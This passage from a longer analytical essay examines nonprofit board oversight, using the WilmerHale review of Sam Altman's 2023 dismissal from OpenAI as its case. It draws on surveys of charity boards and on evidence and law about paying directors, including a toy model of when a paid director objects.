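A special committee of the new board, chaired by Taylor and Summers, hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the former board's advisers, examined more than 30,000 documents, and finished in March 2024. OpenAI released a summary of the findings but not the report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted.

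According to OpenAI's summary, the board acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors and customers had not prompted it.

The firm also criticized how the directors dismissed Altman. They acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They believed dismissing him would ease problems inside management and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company.

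WilmerHale's finding on safety and Toner's account can both be true. She complained that Altman gave the board unreliable information, including about safety processes. A director could lose confidence in him for that reason without believing that any particular product was dangerous. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's original announcement, with its charge that Altman had not been consistently candid, accurately described the directors' reasons. OpenAI did not say in its summary of the review whether the charge was correct.

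Another reason to be careful is that the committee that hired WilmerHale decided what to publish and belonged to a board working with Altman as chief executive. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent, though he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Toner and McCauley had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", in a statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). Without the full report, outsiders can't tell how WilmerHale weighed those accusations.

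### Would paying the directors have helped?

OpenAI's board had paid and unpaid outside directors at the same time, which allows a rough test of whether pay mattered. Zilis, one of the two who received money in 2022, and Toner, who was unpaid, both described a board that got no warning of ChatGPT. The comparison is imperfect because Zilis's payments may have been for other work, but there's no sign that paid directors got better information.

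Lack of time is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Sutskever said that before the autumn of 2023 he rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley, and that each attended board meetings in person only some of the time. He was answering questions from OpenAI's lawyer, who presumably wanted to make the directors look detached from the company, and attending by video can be adequate. But directors with more time could have built relationships with staff, written reporting rules and followed up on the incidents that worried them.

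Lack of time doesn't fully explain the rushed dismissal. The directors could have interviewed the main people in Sutskever's memo in a few days. But every interview would have raised the chance of Altman finding out, and Sutskever, at least, thought Altman would then stop the process. An investigator working for the outside directors might have reduced that risk, but eliminating it would have been hard in a company where the chief executive knew everyone.

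Sutskever blamed the rush on inexperience "in board matters", and there are good reasons to agree. An experienced board would probably have had a successor ready and thought harder about how employees would react. It might also have published enough evidence for employees to understand the decision. His criticism applied to himself too, since he sat on the board and supplied much of its case.

The board's small size had mixed effects. Three more outside directors could have shared the work and provided more contacts inside the company. But if they had been friendly with Altman, the board would have had no majority to dismiss him.

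Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, the outside directors held three of the four remaining seats, so they had the votes to keep Altman out even after Sutskever changed his mind. They gave way because the company's employees were ready to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. The board's dependence on employees and Microsoft best explains the reversal, while poor information better explains why the directors took so long to act and had so little proof when they did. Toner and McCauley concluded more broadly in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their experience supports that view, although a better-prepared dismissal might have gone differently.

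Directors' fees would probably have made the most difference before the crisis. They might have persuaded good candidates to fill the empty seats or allowed one director to spend half the week at OpenAI. They wouldn't have made Altman more forthcoming, and fees at 2024 levels would have done nothing to stop hundreds of employees from leaving for Microsoft. The charity began 2023 with net assets of $18.6 million and spent $2.9 million that year. It could probably have afforded a lawyer and an investigator who answered only to the outside directors, even if the directors had remained unpaid.

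## Why do nonprofit boards often oversee weakly?

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they had not chosen a permanent successor. Most charities would have been in the same position. The *2015 Survey on Board of Directors of Nonprofit Organizations* (Larcker and Meehan, 2015) found that 78% of directors surveyed could not immediately name a permanent successor to their chief executive. The figure was 76% at nonprofits with budgets above $5 million, so a bigger budget doesn't seem to solve the problem.

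Lawyers and economists explain weak nonprofit boards by pointing out that a charity has no owners with a reason to watch its managers. That accounts for much of the problem, but chief executives and directors also report more ordinary difficulties, such as board members with too little time and trouble finding people to join.

### The checks a charity lacks

Hansmann's 1980 theory explains why customers who can't judge quality might trust a seller that pays no profits to owners. But the ban on paying out profits only stops insiders from pocketing a surplus, and they can still waste it. Suppose a for-profit clinic spends $90 on a treatment and charges $100, so its owners keep $10. A nonprofit clinic has no owners to pay, but if nobody presses its managers about costs and the same treatment ends up costing $105, its patients are worse off.

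*Agents Without Principals*, an article in the *New York Law School Law Review*, argues in general terms that without stockholders demanding profits, managers can let costs rise or spend money on activities that customers and donors wouldn't support if they could see them. The waste could exceed the profit an owner would have taken.

The economists Fama and Jensen (1983) explained why people might give money to such organizations anyway. They divided a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the result. They hypothesized that large companies, mutual funds and nonprofits all survive partly because the people who approve and check decisions are separate from those who propose and carry them out. At an AI developer, managers would propose and carry out a model's release, while the board would approve it beforehand and review it afterwards.

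Donors benefit from a nonprofit's lack of owners because no stockholder can end up with their gifts. Managers could still spend the money badly, and donors rely on the board to prevent that. Fama and Jensen observed that nonprofit directors often give substantial amounts of their own money or time, which reassures other donors that they take the job seriously. By this reasoning, an unpaid board is more credible because its members are giving something up. The argument is strongest for a charity that needs next year's donations, since donors who lose faith in the board can stop giving.

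Company boards can be passive too, but a badly run company also faces pressure from outside the boardroom, and most of that pressure depends on having stockholders.

| Pressure on a company's managers | How it works | Nearest equivalent at a charity |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholder votes | Stockholders can elect new directors | Usually none, though members elect directors at some charities |
| Share price | Investors who lose confidence sell, and everyone can see the price fall | Donors can stop giving, often without explaining why |
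| Takeover | A buyer can acquire a badly run company and replace its managers | None, since a charity has no shares to buy |
| Stockholder lawsuits | Stockholders can sue directors for breaching their duties | Attorneys general and fellow directors can sue, but donors and beneficiaries generally cannot |
| Stock-based pay | Managers gain when stockholders do | A charity can pay bonuses, but needs some other measure of success |

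Lenders and competitors put pressure on charities as well as companies. A nonprofit hospital that loses patients to a competitor, or struggles to repay a loan, has to change something. But a prosperous charity can drift a long way from its mission without giving its lenders any reason to complain.

### How active are nonprofit boards?

*Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (Ostrower, 2007) reported on the first nationally representative survey of how American charities govern themselves. In 2005, the Urban Institute, a policy research organization, mailed questionnaires to the chief executives of a random sample of charities and received 5,115 replies, a response rate of 41%. The chief executives rated how active their boards were in eleven kinds of work, from fundraising to reviewing the accounts.

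Only 52% of respondents described their boards as very active in financial oversight. Among charities with a paid chief executive, 54% said the board was very active in evaluating that person. Boards paid less attention to the charity's work, with just 32% very active in monitoring programs and services and 24% not even somewhat active. Twenty-six percent of boards did not check at least every two years whether the charity was accomplishing its mission.

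That last figure matters most for mission drift, which clean accounts won't reveal.

Still, "very active" is a high standard, and most of the chief executives weren't unhappy with their boards. Only 18% rated their board's financial oversight as fair or poor, though 29% gave those ratings to its monitoring of programs and 51% to its monitoring of its own performance.

Larcker and Meehan, who taught at Stanford's business school, surveyed 924 nonprofit directors, rather than chief executives, in autumn 2014. They worked with BoardSource, a nonprofit that supports and studies boards, and GuideStar, which publishes information about charities. Meehan concluded that most nonprofit boards "fall far short". Lynch (2015) wrote in Stanford's announcement that the results supported a long-held hypothesis that many nonprofit boards are ineffective.

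*A deeper look at a new survey of nonprofit boards* (In Trust, 2015) disputed this reading, pointing out that positive answers outnumbered negative ones on the key questions. The objection is largely right. Larcker and Meehan wrote that nearly a third of directors were dissatisfied with their board's ability to evaluate the organization's performance, but that figure combines the 20% who were dissatisfied with the 12% who answered "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied".

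Other headline results also counted middle answers as negative. Larcker and Meehan reported that 46% of directors had little or no confidence that the data they reviewed captured the organization's success, but that figure includes everyone who chose 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. They also reported that 48% didn't consider their fellow directors very engaged, but 37% called their colleagues "moderately" engaged and only 11% chose one of the two lower answers.

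Moderate engagement may be enough for the board of a small museum with steady finances, but it would be less reassuring on a board that had to read safety test results and decide whether to delay a product.

Some of the survey's other questions were about facts instead of opinions, and the answers varied a lot with the size of the organization.

| Answer given by directors | Budget under $500,000 | $500,000 to $5 million | Over $5 million |
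|---|---|---|---|
| No audit committee | 72% | 34% | 12% |
| Board never formally reviews the chief executive | 26% | 10% | 2% |
| No annual performance targets for the chief executive | 51% | 39% | 22% |
| Board never evaluates itself | 46% | 37% | 21% |
| No succession plan | 76% | 75% | 52% |
| Could not immediately name a successor | 75% | 83% | 76% |

Nearly all the larger nonprofits had an audit committee and reviewed their chief executive, so missing procedures, except those for succession, explain weak oversight mainly at small organizations. Directors of the larger nonprofits gave a median estimate of 120 days to find a permanent successor to the chief executive, compared with 60 at the smallest. A board that expects a four-month search has a strong reason to put up with its current chief executive.

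Even the "larger" group had a median budget of only $18 million. *Board Study Slanted Too Much Toward Smaller Charities* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2007) reports that the nonprofit finance expert Dan Prives criticized Ostrower's sample for a similar reason, because nearly 85% of its charities spent less than $2 million a year. His criticism is fair for the overall percentages, but Ostrower deliberately sampled enough large charities to compare them with small ones. Her top category started at $40 million a year, which is tiny next to a business with quarterly revenue of $10 billion.

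The most recent national survey is BoardSource's Leading with Intent. Its 2026 sample was 468 public charities, according to BoardSource's *What is Leading with Intent?* page. The survey's first brief covers board size, term limits, committees, meetings and recruitment, so it is more useful for seeing how boards are organized than for judging how well they monitor. The sample also wasn't random. According to BoardSource's *Survey collection*, any nonprofit's chief executive or board chair could take part between June and August 2026, in exchange for a set of governance materials. Leaders who volunteer for a governance survey probably care more about governance than most.

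The 2023 round of BoardSource's Leading with Intent survey had answers from 410 chief executives and 133 board chairs, mostly at small and mid-sized charities. BoardSource's *Overview of LWI Participants* reports that boards consistently rated themselves strong on mission and financial stewardship but weaker on fundraising and strategy. Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Leading with Intent Survey* (2026), which summarizes the findings, reports that boards also spent too little time learning about their organizations' programs. A board that knows too little about the programs is unlikely to protect the mission well. The self-ratings may be too generous, or directors may think of protecting the mission as something they do in meetings.

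### Self-reports and actual conduct

All these surveys rely on people describing their own organizations, and nobody checked the answers by sitting in on meetings or reading the minutes. Ostrower warned that her respondents might describe their own charities too favorably, which would make boards look more active than they were. She also surveyed chief executives, whom boards are meant to monitor and who may think highly of a board that rarely asks awkward questions.

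A board member could answer a researcher honestly and still mislead them. For example, the board chairman at St. Clare's Hospital, who overlooked the missing pension contributions, could have said in good faith that his board received the accounts.

Ostrower argued that flattering answers shouldn't distort comparisons between groups of charities, because no group had an obvious reason to flatter more than another. This is reasonable, but chief executives may have different standards. One with a demanding board may have a stricter idea of "very active" than one who has never answered to such a board. If so, Ostrower would have underestimated the differences between good and bad boards.

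Her questions about business deals with directors are more informative because they concern specific events. In the previous two years, 21% of charities had bought or rented something from a director or a director's company. Among those spending more than $10 million a year, more than 41% had. The true numbers could be higher. Of the charities that reported no such deals, 75% did not require directors to disclose their interests in companies that did business with the charity, so some chief executives may not have known about the deals.

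Deals with a director's firm can help a charity, since the firm may offer a discount. About half of the charities with such deals said they had paid less than the market price for something, but discounts were much less common at large charities. Hansmann's *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (1981) called for a stricter rule on self-dealing at nonprofits than at business corporations. Nonprofits have no stockholders, so outsiders have fewer ways to challenge a bad deal, which makes the proposal easier to defend.

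Large charities had better rules but didn't always use them. Among charities that did business with their directors, 97% of those spending over $40 million had a written conflict-of-interest policy, compared with 30% of those spending under $100,000. Yet other board members reviewed and approved the deals in advance at only 66% of the largest charities, compared with 90% of the smallest. Someone at the largest charities presumably handled many of the deals under the policy, but a director who sees that the charity has a good policy could easily assume that a colleague is applying it.

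The surveys also don't show whether more active boards produce better results. In presenting the Stanford survey, Larcker said that the value of good governance "shows up in results". He and Meehan asked about serious problems over the previous ten years. Serious financial difficulty had occurred at 29% of the nonprofits, the board had asked the chief executive to leave at 12%, and employees or directors had committed fraud at 4%. But they didn't report whether nonprofits with audit committees and performance targets had fewer of these problems. Dismissals are also hard to interpret, because one could mean either that the board had chosen badly or that it was doing its job.

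### Which boards do more?

Ostrower looked for features associated with more active boards, controlling for each charity's size, field and sources of funding. One result bears directly on the theory about missing owners. At charities whose members elected at least one director, boards were more active in eight of the eleven kinds of work, including financial oversight and monitoring programs. Members have no claim on a charity's money, but they can vote, as stockholders do, and directors may work harder when someone outside the board can replace them.

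There is also some support for Fama and Jensen's argument for separating managers from monitors. Boards on which the chief executive had a vote were less active in financial oversight and in setting policy, and no more active in anything else. Their charities were also less likely to have an outside audit or a whistleblower protection policy. A third of the charities gave their chief executive a vote, though only 21% of those with a paid chief executive did. Just before Altman's dismissal, half of OpenAI's directors were also its executives.

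How boards recruit seems to matter at least as much. When charities looked for directors willing to give time, their boards were more active in every kind of work except trying to influence public policy. When they favored friends or acquaintances of current directors, their boards were less active in everything except fundraising. A friend may be reluctant to ask a hard question in front of the person who invited them. Friends also tend to know the same people, which makes it harder for a board to hear from someone the chief executive hasn't chosen.

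Boards were also less active in every respect at charities that had trouble recruiting directors. Among the chief executives, 70% said finding directors was difficult and 20% said it was very difficult. In BoardSource's 2023 survey, the reasons for this difficulty included too few interested people, too few people with the right skills, and the time involved.

A charity that can't find enough directors will be tempted to accept people who can't do the work. But a passive board may itself cause the shortage by putting little effort into recruiting, or a domineering chief executive may drive away people who would have been active directors. Ostrower measured everything at the same time, so she couldn't separate these possibilities. BoardSource acknowledges the same limit in its 2026 survey. Good management may also produce good boards, because a competent chief executive will prepare useful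 papers and welcome capable directors.

Some common remedies looked weaker in Ostrower's results. Charities whose directors also sat on company boards were more likely to have outside audits, audit committees, conflict-of-interest policies and protections for employees who complained, but their boards were more active only in financial oversight. Large boards, which regulators sometimes blame for inattention, were no less active than small ones and did more in a few areas, such as fundraising.

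Boards of charities that had hired a professional chief executive were more active in evaluating that executive and overseeing finances, but less active in monitoring programs and their own performance. Ostrower concluded that the board's role shifts toward overseeing the person in charge. This division of work is sensible, since a volunteer can't run a hospital ward, but it means that directors learn about programs mostly through the person they are evaluating. OpenAI's directors learned about safety reviews in roughly the same way.

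### Are company boards any better?

Executives don't always rate company boards highly either. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported that 29% of executives rated their board's overall effectiveness as good or excellent, 56% as fair and 15% as poor. Most thought their directors understood corporate strategy, but only half said their boards had a strong understanding of cybersecurity and data privacy weaknesses, or of the effects of new technology.

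PwC and The Conference Board (2023) surveyed more than 600 executives of public companies in autumn 2022. Many doubted that their boards could ask probing questions or make decisions consistent with the company's purpose and values. Public companies usually pay their directors well, yet people make much the same complaints about charity boards.

Satisfaction surveys give no good reason to think nonprofit boards are much worse than corporate ones. In Ostrower's survey, 29% of nonprofit chief executives rated their boards only fair or poor at monitoring programs, while 71% of the corporate executives rated theirs that low overall. This gap may not mean nonprofit boards are better, because the questions were different and the nonprofit executives may have rated their boards generously out of gratitude to people working for free.

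*What Can For-Profit and Nonprofit Boards Learn from Each Other?* (Donatiello, Larcker and Tayan, 2015) uses the Stanford survey to argue that nonprofit boards were deficient in areas such as auditing and setting targets for the chief executive. Its advice is probably sound for small charities, which were the least likely to do these things. But Ostrower's results on chief executives who vote on the board are a reason to copy companies selectively, because companies give their chief executives board seats more often than nonprofits do.

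There is also some evidence from businesses that charities run or control. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) describes their record as one of "prolonged economic success rather than rampant organizational inefficiency". This helps answer the example of the clinic whose costs drift upward, but a business can also pursue the wrong goal efficiently.

Weak boards can do more damage at charities than at companies, even if they are equally common at both, because fewer other people are in a position to catch what a charity's directors miss.

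### When the charity controls a very large company

OpenAI doesn't have the same shortage of formal procedures. By 2024 it had an audit committee and a committee for safety and security, and it can afford any adviser its directors want. Recruiting directors should also be easier for OpenAI than for small charities, which struggle to find anyone at all. It can offer influence over one of the world's most closely watched companies, and in 2024 it paid outside directors fees of up to about $140,000. However much it spends, it could still choose directors who are too close to management.

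Fundraising is another distraction that a rich charity can avoid. In Ostrower's survey, charities that looked for directors with fundraising ability had boards that did less to monitor programs and set policy. The OpenAI Foundation held $167 billion at the end of 2025, so it does not need to choose directors for their fundraising ability.

But wealth also removes the check that Fama and Jensen relied on. The Foundation's wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI Group, so if every donor stopped giving in protest, it would have little effect on the company.

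Controlling a company exposes a nonprofit to some of the outside pressure that nonprofits usually lack. OpenAI Group competes for customers and has investors who want a return, and a stock market listing would add a share price. These pressures should help prevent waste by managers. But investors mostly press for growth and revenue, so they could make mission drift more likely. They also can't replace the board or sell control to a buyer who would.

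Other causes of weak oversight apply almost unchanged to the Foundation. It has no members or stockholders who could vote its directors out. Success is also hard to measure. Nearly half of the directors in the Stanford survey were at most moderately confident in their data on whether the organization was achieving its mission, and many of them ran schools, museums and health services. "Benefiting all of humanity" is much harder to assess than exam results or hospital infections. A company's revenue is easy to measure, and directors can come to treat it as a sign that the mission is going well.

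Directors of ordinary nonprofits know less than their chief executives. In the Stanford survey, 92% of directors said that the chief executive understood the mission and strategy very or extremely well, but only 73% said so of the board. The gap is probably wider at an AI developer, where directors may need technical knowledge that few outsiders have and access to unreleased systems to understand a decision.

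Lack of time is the cause a rich charity could address most directly. The Foundation could ask its outside directors for two days a week, instead of the five hours OpenAI reported for 2024, and pay them for it. Ostrower's results suggest that this might help, but she studied charities that looked for people willing to give their time, and paid hours may not have the same effect.

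## Does paying directors make them better monitors?

Paying directors probably makes them attend more meetings. Whether it also makes them more willing to object depends largely on who decides if they keep their seats. Economists have measured the effect on attendance at listed companies, but the evidence on charities below consists mostly of surveys, pay figures and the opinions of people who had already taken a side.

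### Arguments for a fee

The simplest argument for paying directors is that monitoring takes time capable people could sell elsewhere, and a fee lets them turn down other work. But the fee improves oversight only if they spend the extra time on monitoring. A director who gives up a consulting client could spend the free day reading safety results, or could join another board.

NHS foundation trusts, the semi-independent bodies that run many of England's public hospitals, advertised outside directorships at about £13,000 a year for five days a month, or roughly £220 a day (Wheaton, 2019, *Payment for university governors?*). The time commitment is almost twice the five hours a week that OpenAI reported for its directors in 2024, for a small fraction of the pay. However, the advertisements don't record the hours directors actually worked, and the figures don't show whether the hospitals got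 better oversight than volunteers would have given them.

A fee might also bring in people who can't afford to serve unpaid. With more candidates, a board should depend less on recruiting friends of its current members, a practice that Ostrower linked to less active boards. But the existing directors still choose the new ones. *Foundation Trustee Fees* (Ahn, Eisenberg and Khamvongsa, 2003), a Georgetown University study of US grant-making foundations, says that foundations had repeatedly turned down candidates who "didn't fit in" or would be too probing.

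Nonprofit Quarterly's *Time to Stop Excusing the Inexcusable* cites a 2001 study in which minorities made up only 10% of foundation board members. Their share was 11.6% at independent foundations, 55.3% of which paid trustees, and 2.2% at family foundations, 27.9% of which paid them. Family foundations often appoint relatives, which is a likelier explanation for the difference than trustee pay.

Pay may also make it easier to demand good service from directors. A writer in the trade magazine Welsh Housing Quarterly, with experience on both sides of the boardroom table, wrote that executives often feel uncomfortable asking much of volunteers, and had heard volunteers question the need for board evaluations. Peter Malpas, a housing policy professor, told Building, another trade magazine, that paying board members creates a strong case for appraising them every year. A board can appraise volunteers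 too, so a fee helps only if it makes colleagues more willing to say someone is doing a poor job.

### Arguments against a fee

Paying directors changes who wants to join the board. A fee of $140,000 a year might attract people who are indifferent to the mission, and the board may not be able to tell them apart in an interview from people who care about it and might have joined unpaid. People who already earn far more than the fee are unlikely to join for the money, but for the same reason the fee is unlikely to persuade them to spend much time on the work.

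Pay may also weaken the commitment that directors already have, an effect economists call crowding out. A director who saw board work as a contribution starts to treat it as a job and does only what the fee seems to cover. When England's housing regulator proposed letting nonprofit landlords pay their boards, the landlord Arhag warned of a "mercenary element", according to Building's *Housing Corporation proposal would introduce 'mercenary element', says Arhag HA*. Its chief executive said its board members had joined out of commitment to the local community. However, Arhag had no experience of paid boards to support its prediction.

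A paid director also risks losing that pay by objecting when managers influence who stays on the board, either formally or through the directors who vote on reappointments. In *If paying us is the solution, then what is the problem?*, a columnist for Building worried, based on the experience of local councils, that paid members would be harder to persuade to step down. Directors who badly want to keep their seats may also avoid objecting.

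British employment law does, however, give a slight reason to think that pay helps. Reseigh writes in *Housing association board members* that paid board members will almost certainly have legal protection against retaliation for whistleblowing. Volunteers may not have this protection.

### A toy model with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how a fee can lead a director to attend every meeting and still make her less willing to object.

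Suppose a board meets ten times a year. Attending costs one director $1,000 in lost time at four of the meetings, $3,000 at another four and $6,000 at the remaining two. She gets satisfaction worth $2,000 from each meeting she attends. Without a fee, she attends only the four meetings that cost her $1,000. With a fee of $2,000 a meeting she attends eight, and with a fee of $5,000 she attends all ten.

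At one meeting, the managers propose releasing a product that she considers unsafe. She objects if

G > E + p × V

G is the expected gain to the mission and her reputation, E is the effort of preparing her case, p is the chance that she will lose her seat for objecting, and V is what the seat is worth to her.

Changing the decision would be worth $150,000 to her, and she thinks she has a 20% chance of doing it. She also expects $10,000 worth of respect from people whose opinion she values, so G is $40,000. Her effort, E, is $15,000. To find V, she adds up her fees and satisfaction over the next three years and subtracts the cost of her time. p is 25% if managers influence reappointment and 5% if they don't.

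| | No fee | $2,000 a meeting | $5,000 a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings attended each year | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Value of the seat over three years (V) | $12,000 | $48,000 | $126,000 |
| Cost of objecting when managers influence reappointment | $18,000 | $27,000 | $46,500 |
| Cost of objecting when they don't | $15,600 | $17,400 | $21,300 |
| Expected gain from objecting (G) | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

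If the director receives the $5,000 fee and managers influence her reappointment, she expects to lose more by objecting than she would gain, so she attends every meeting but says nothing. If managers have no such influence, the same fee works very well, because she attends every meeting and objects. Without a fee, she is willing to object in either case, but she misses six out of ten meetings and can't challenge proposals that come up while she is away.

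When managers do have influence, the $2,000 fee gives the best result of the three, because the director attends eight meetings and is still willing to speak up. But if the fee crowded out all of her $2,000 of satisfaction, she would go back to attending four.

The result depends on the numbers assumed. A director who cared enough about the unsafe product to value her objection at $50,000 would speak up at any of these fees. A billionaire to whom the money made little difference might also speak up.

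### Evidence from companies

In *Do directors perform for pay?*, Adams and Ferreira (2008) tested the attendance part of this argument by following outside directors of listed companies from 1996 to 2003, when many companies paid a fee for each board meeting. Directors were less likely to have attendance problems where the fees were higher. Adams and Ferreira found this surprising because the fees averaged only about $1,000, a small fraction of a typical director's wealth. They had reported the same pattern in two non-overlapping sets of data in an earlier version of the paper (Adams and Ferreira, 2005).

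The study gives good reason to think that even small fees affect behavior. But it measured attendance, and a director can attend every meeting without challenging anything. Companies also set their own fees, so those that paid more may have differed in other ways that improved attendance.

Most companies have since dropped meeting fees. Pearl Meyer's *Boards Strike Meeting Fees Amid Rising Workloads* reports that only 10% of 1,400 companies still paid them for board meetings, based on a survey the pay consultancy ran with a directors' association. Many moved the money into annual retainers. A retainer is simpler, but it gives a director less reason to attend any particular meeting, and she still has just as much to lose if she falls out with the people who control her seat.

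Companies also pay directors in stock, which has a stronger effect on their incentives. In *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors*, Yermack (2004) studied Fortune 500 companies and found that pay, the risk of losing the seat, and the chance of joining other boards together made an outside director about 11 cents richer for every $1,000 increase in the company's value. A typical swing in performance (one standard deviation) changed the director's wealth by about $285,000.

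Tying directors' pay to the company's value helps align them with stockholders at an ordinary company. At a company controlled by a charity, it could discourage directors from doing their most important job. If delaying a risky AI model cut the company's value by $10 billion, a director with the average incentive Yermack estimated would lose about $1.1 million. A flat fee avoids this particular problem.

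Directors' concern for their reputation may offset their fear of losing a seat. Masulis (2013) found that directors seemed to care more about their reputation at the largest companies they served, and concluded that this concern outweighed their wish to keep those prestigious seats. This is a reason to doubt that a well-known director would stay silent for a fee, and it suggests that G may be larger than in the invented example.

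In *Reputation Penalties for Poor Monitoring of Executive Pay*, Ertimur and Maber studied directors after the stock-option backdating scandal of 2006–2007, in which companies made executives' options more valuable by pretending to have granted them on earlier dates. Directors on the pay committees at those companies lost votes and were more likely to leave the board. But directors of those companies suffered no similar penalty on their other boards. The lost votes came from stockholders, so at most charities any punishment would have to come from colleagues, the press or regulators.

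### Evidence from foundations and housing associations

Ahn and colleagues examined tax returns, mostly for 1998, from 176 of the largest US foundations and 62 smaller ones. Sixty-four percent of the large foundations and 79% of the smaller ones paid their trustees. Together they paid $44.9 million, including $13.8 million to banks that served as trustees.

Some of the payments are hard to explain as pay for directors' time. The Gladys Krieble Delmas Foundation paid each of its three board members $81,234 for what they said was two to six hours of work a week, or between $260 and $780 an hour. OpenAI's reported figures imply that its highest-paid directors earned roughly $540 an hour in 2024, which is within that range. Trustees generally spent little time on foundation business, although foundations often reported their hours on the tax form in vague terms such as "as needed".

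The researchers concluded that there was little evidence that fees were essential to good grant-making. They pointed to well-run foundations that paid nothing, including Hewlett, Packard and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. These examples suggest that a rich foundation can find good trustees without paying them. They don't show that fees have no effect, because the researchers compared payments and never measured how well trustees monitored. The researchers also chose the smaller foundations from recommendations and warned that the sample wasn't necessarily representative.

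They proposed capping pay at $8,000 a year, based on a month's work at an annual salary of $96,000. They had considered a complete ban but worried that it would exclude people who needed the money. *Criteria for Philanthropy at Its Best* (2009), published by NCRP, an advocacy group that monitors foundations, was slightly stricter. It recommended that trustees serve unpaid unless they were also chief executives or had lower incomes, and said that research didn't support the claim that paid boards served their institutions better.

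English housing associations, nonprofit landlords like Arhag, allow a comparison of boards before and after a change in the rules on pay. Their regulator had capped payments at £50 a year for each board member, Building reported. In July 2003 it raised the limit to as much as £20,000, with the top amount intended only for chairs of very large associations, according to Public Finance's *RSLs can now pay board members* (2003). Few associations paid at first. Public Finance's *RSLs take time to pay boards* (2004) reported that only 25 of about 2,000 were doing so sixteen months after the change.

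A survey for the National Housing Federation, the landlords' trade body, found that by 2009 about 35% of housing associations paid some or all of their board members. Among those with turnover above £100 million, the share was 94%. Associations that paid were "overwhelmingly positive" about the effect on governance, according to Construction News' *One In Three Social Landlords Pays Board Members According To New Research* (2009), but they were judging their own decision. The survey's lead author, Lucy Ferman, added that many associations, including some large ones, governed themselves effectively with volunteers.

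In Welsh Housing Quarterly's *The WHQ debate 2009* (2009), Chris O'Meara of Cadwyn Housing Association, who opposed payment, reported that associations in England's annual survey of board pay mentioned better corporate performance less than any other benefit. Ferman, who chaired the debate, said there was some evidence linking pay to performance, but the published account gives no details. Even a strong link would be hard to interpret, because the largest associations were the most likely to pay and could also afford better managers, advisers and computer systems.

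Paying board members became more common anyway. Welsh associations still couldn't do it at the time of that debate, but 80% did by 2025, up from 70% a year earlier, according to the *CEO Pay Transparency Report* (2025). Boards may have found that fees worked, or they may have felt obliged to match other associations. Arhag had predicted "general pressure to pay" once the regulator allowed it.

None of this isolates the effect of pay on monitoring. A better test would compare similar organizations where the board did not itself choose which directors to pay. The English rule change comes close to meeting that condition. A researcher could compare English and Welsh associations before and after 2003 on outcomes that directors influence, such as how quickly boards dealt with failing managers or unsafe buildings.

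### Immunity for volunteers

American law gives volunteer directors some protection from liability that paid directors don't get. Under the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, codified in the United States Code as *Volunteer Protection* (2020), a nonprofit's volunteers are generally not liable for harm they cause while acting within their responsibilities. This covers ordinary carelessness but not gross negligence, recklessness, crimes or deliberate misconduct. Congress wanted to stop the fear of lawsuits from driving people away from boards and other voluntary work.

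Under the Act, a director counts as a volunteer only if they receive no more than $500 a year beyond expenses. The Act doesn't say who must pay the money, so a charity director who takes a larger fee from a related company probably loses the protection too. The Act also covers only services for nonprofits and government bodies. By that wording, it would not protect even an unpaid director of the OpenAI Foundation for decisions made as a director of the for-profit OpenAI Group.

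Losing immunity probably has little effect on oversight, because the Act doesn't shield even volunteers from lawsuits by the nonprofit itself or by the government, which a director who ignored the mission would have most reason to fear. Section 5239 of the California Corporations Code, which separately protects volunteer directors, also doesn't apply when the attorney general sues. In theory, the remaining risk could make a paid director more careful or scare off a good candidate, but insurance can cover much of it.

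### Limits on paying charity directors

Section 5227 of the California Corporations Code allows no more than 49% of a charity's directors to be "interested persons", meaning people the charity has paid for services in the past 12 months, as employees, contractors or otherwise, and their close relatives. A court can correct a violation by removing directors or enlarging the board.

The rule exempts reasonable fees for serving as a director. A charity could therefore pay every director and still comply, as long as most of them did no other paid work for it and had no close relatives who did. Section 5235 of the same code also lets the board set its own members' pay if the amount is just and reasonable.

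The rule refers to pay "by the corporation", so it may not count pay from a business that the charity controls. Three of the six members of OpenAI's board in November 2023 were executives, which would have broken the 49% limit if the charity had paid their salaries, but most of the payroll had moved to its businesses. OpenAI's charity is also a Delaware corporation, but according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law*, California's attorney general takes the position that out-of-state nonprofits are subject to provisions of the state's code when they do business there.

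The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, says in *Paying a trustee for carrying out trustee duties* (2025) that charities should consider paying trustees for serving as trustees only in exceptional circumstances and for a limited time. A charity might, for example, pay a trustee who closely supervises an inexperienced stand-in while the chief executive is on leave.

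To pay a trustee, the charity needs either a clear power in its governing document or the Commission's permission. To get permission, it must explain why it can't recruit unpaid trustees. If it breaks the rules, the trustee who received the money, or all the trustees together, may have to repay it. The Commission also warns that a paid trustee can gain too much influence and that the other trustees may struggle to judge that person's work fairly.

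Some large charities have obtained permission to pay their trustees or already have the power to do so. Wheaton reports that research in 2017 found that 16 of the UK's 100 largest charities paid at least one trustee. The Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, has paid its trustees since 2000. In 2017 it paid its chair £142,000 and most other trustees £71,000. A government-commissioned review proposed in 2012 that any charity with an income above £1 million be allowed to pay its trustees without asking permission. Charities were divided over the proposal, and the government didn't adopt it.

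### Who pays, and who does the digging

Paying directors doesn't determine who provides the money or whether the directors have staff, though people often argue as if it did. A charity can pay its directors generously and give them no staff, or it can hire investigators for a board of volunteers.

The Wellcome Trust pays its trustees itself, whereas OpenAI's directors in 2024 received their fees from the businesses they oversaw. This matters because directors who shut down or shrink a business that pays them could end their own fees, while a charity with other savings could keep paying its directors. The English rules still apply if a charity's subsidiary pays the fees.

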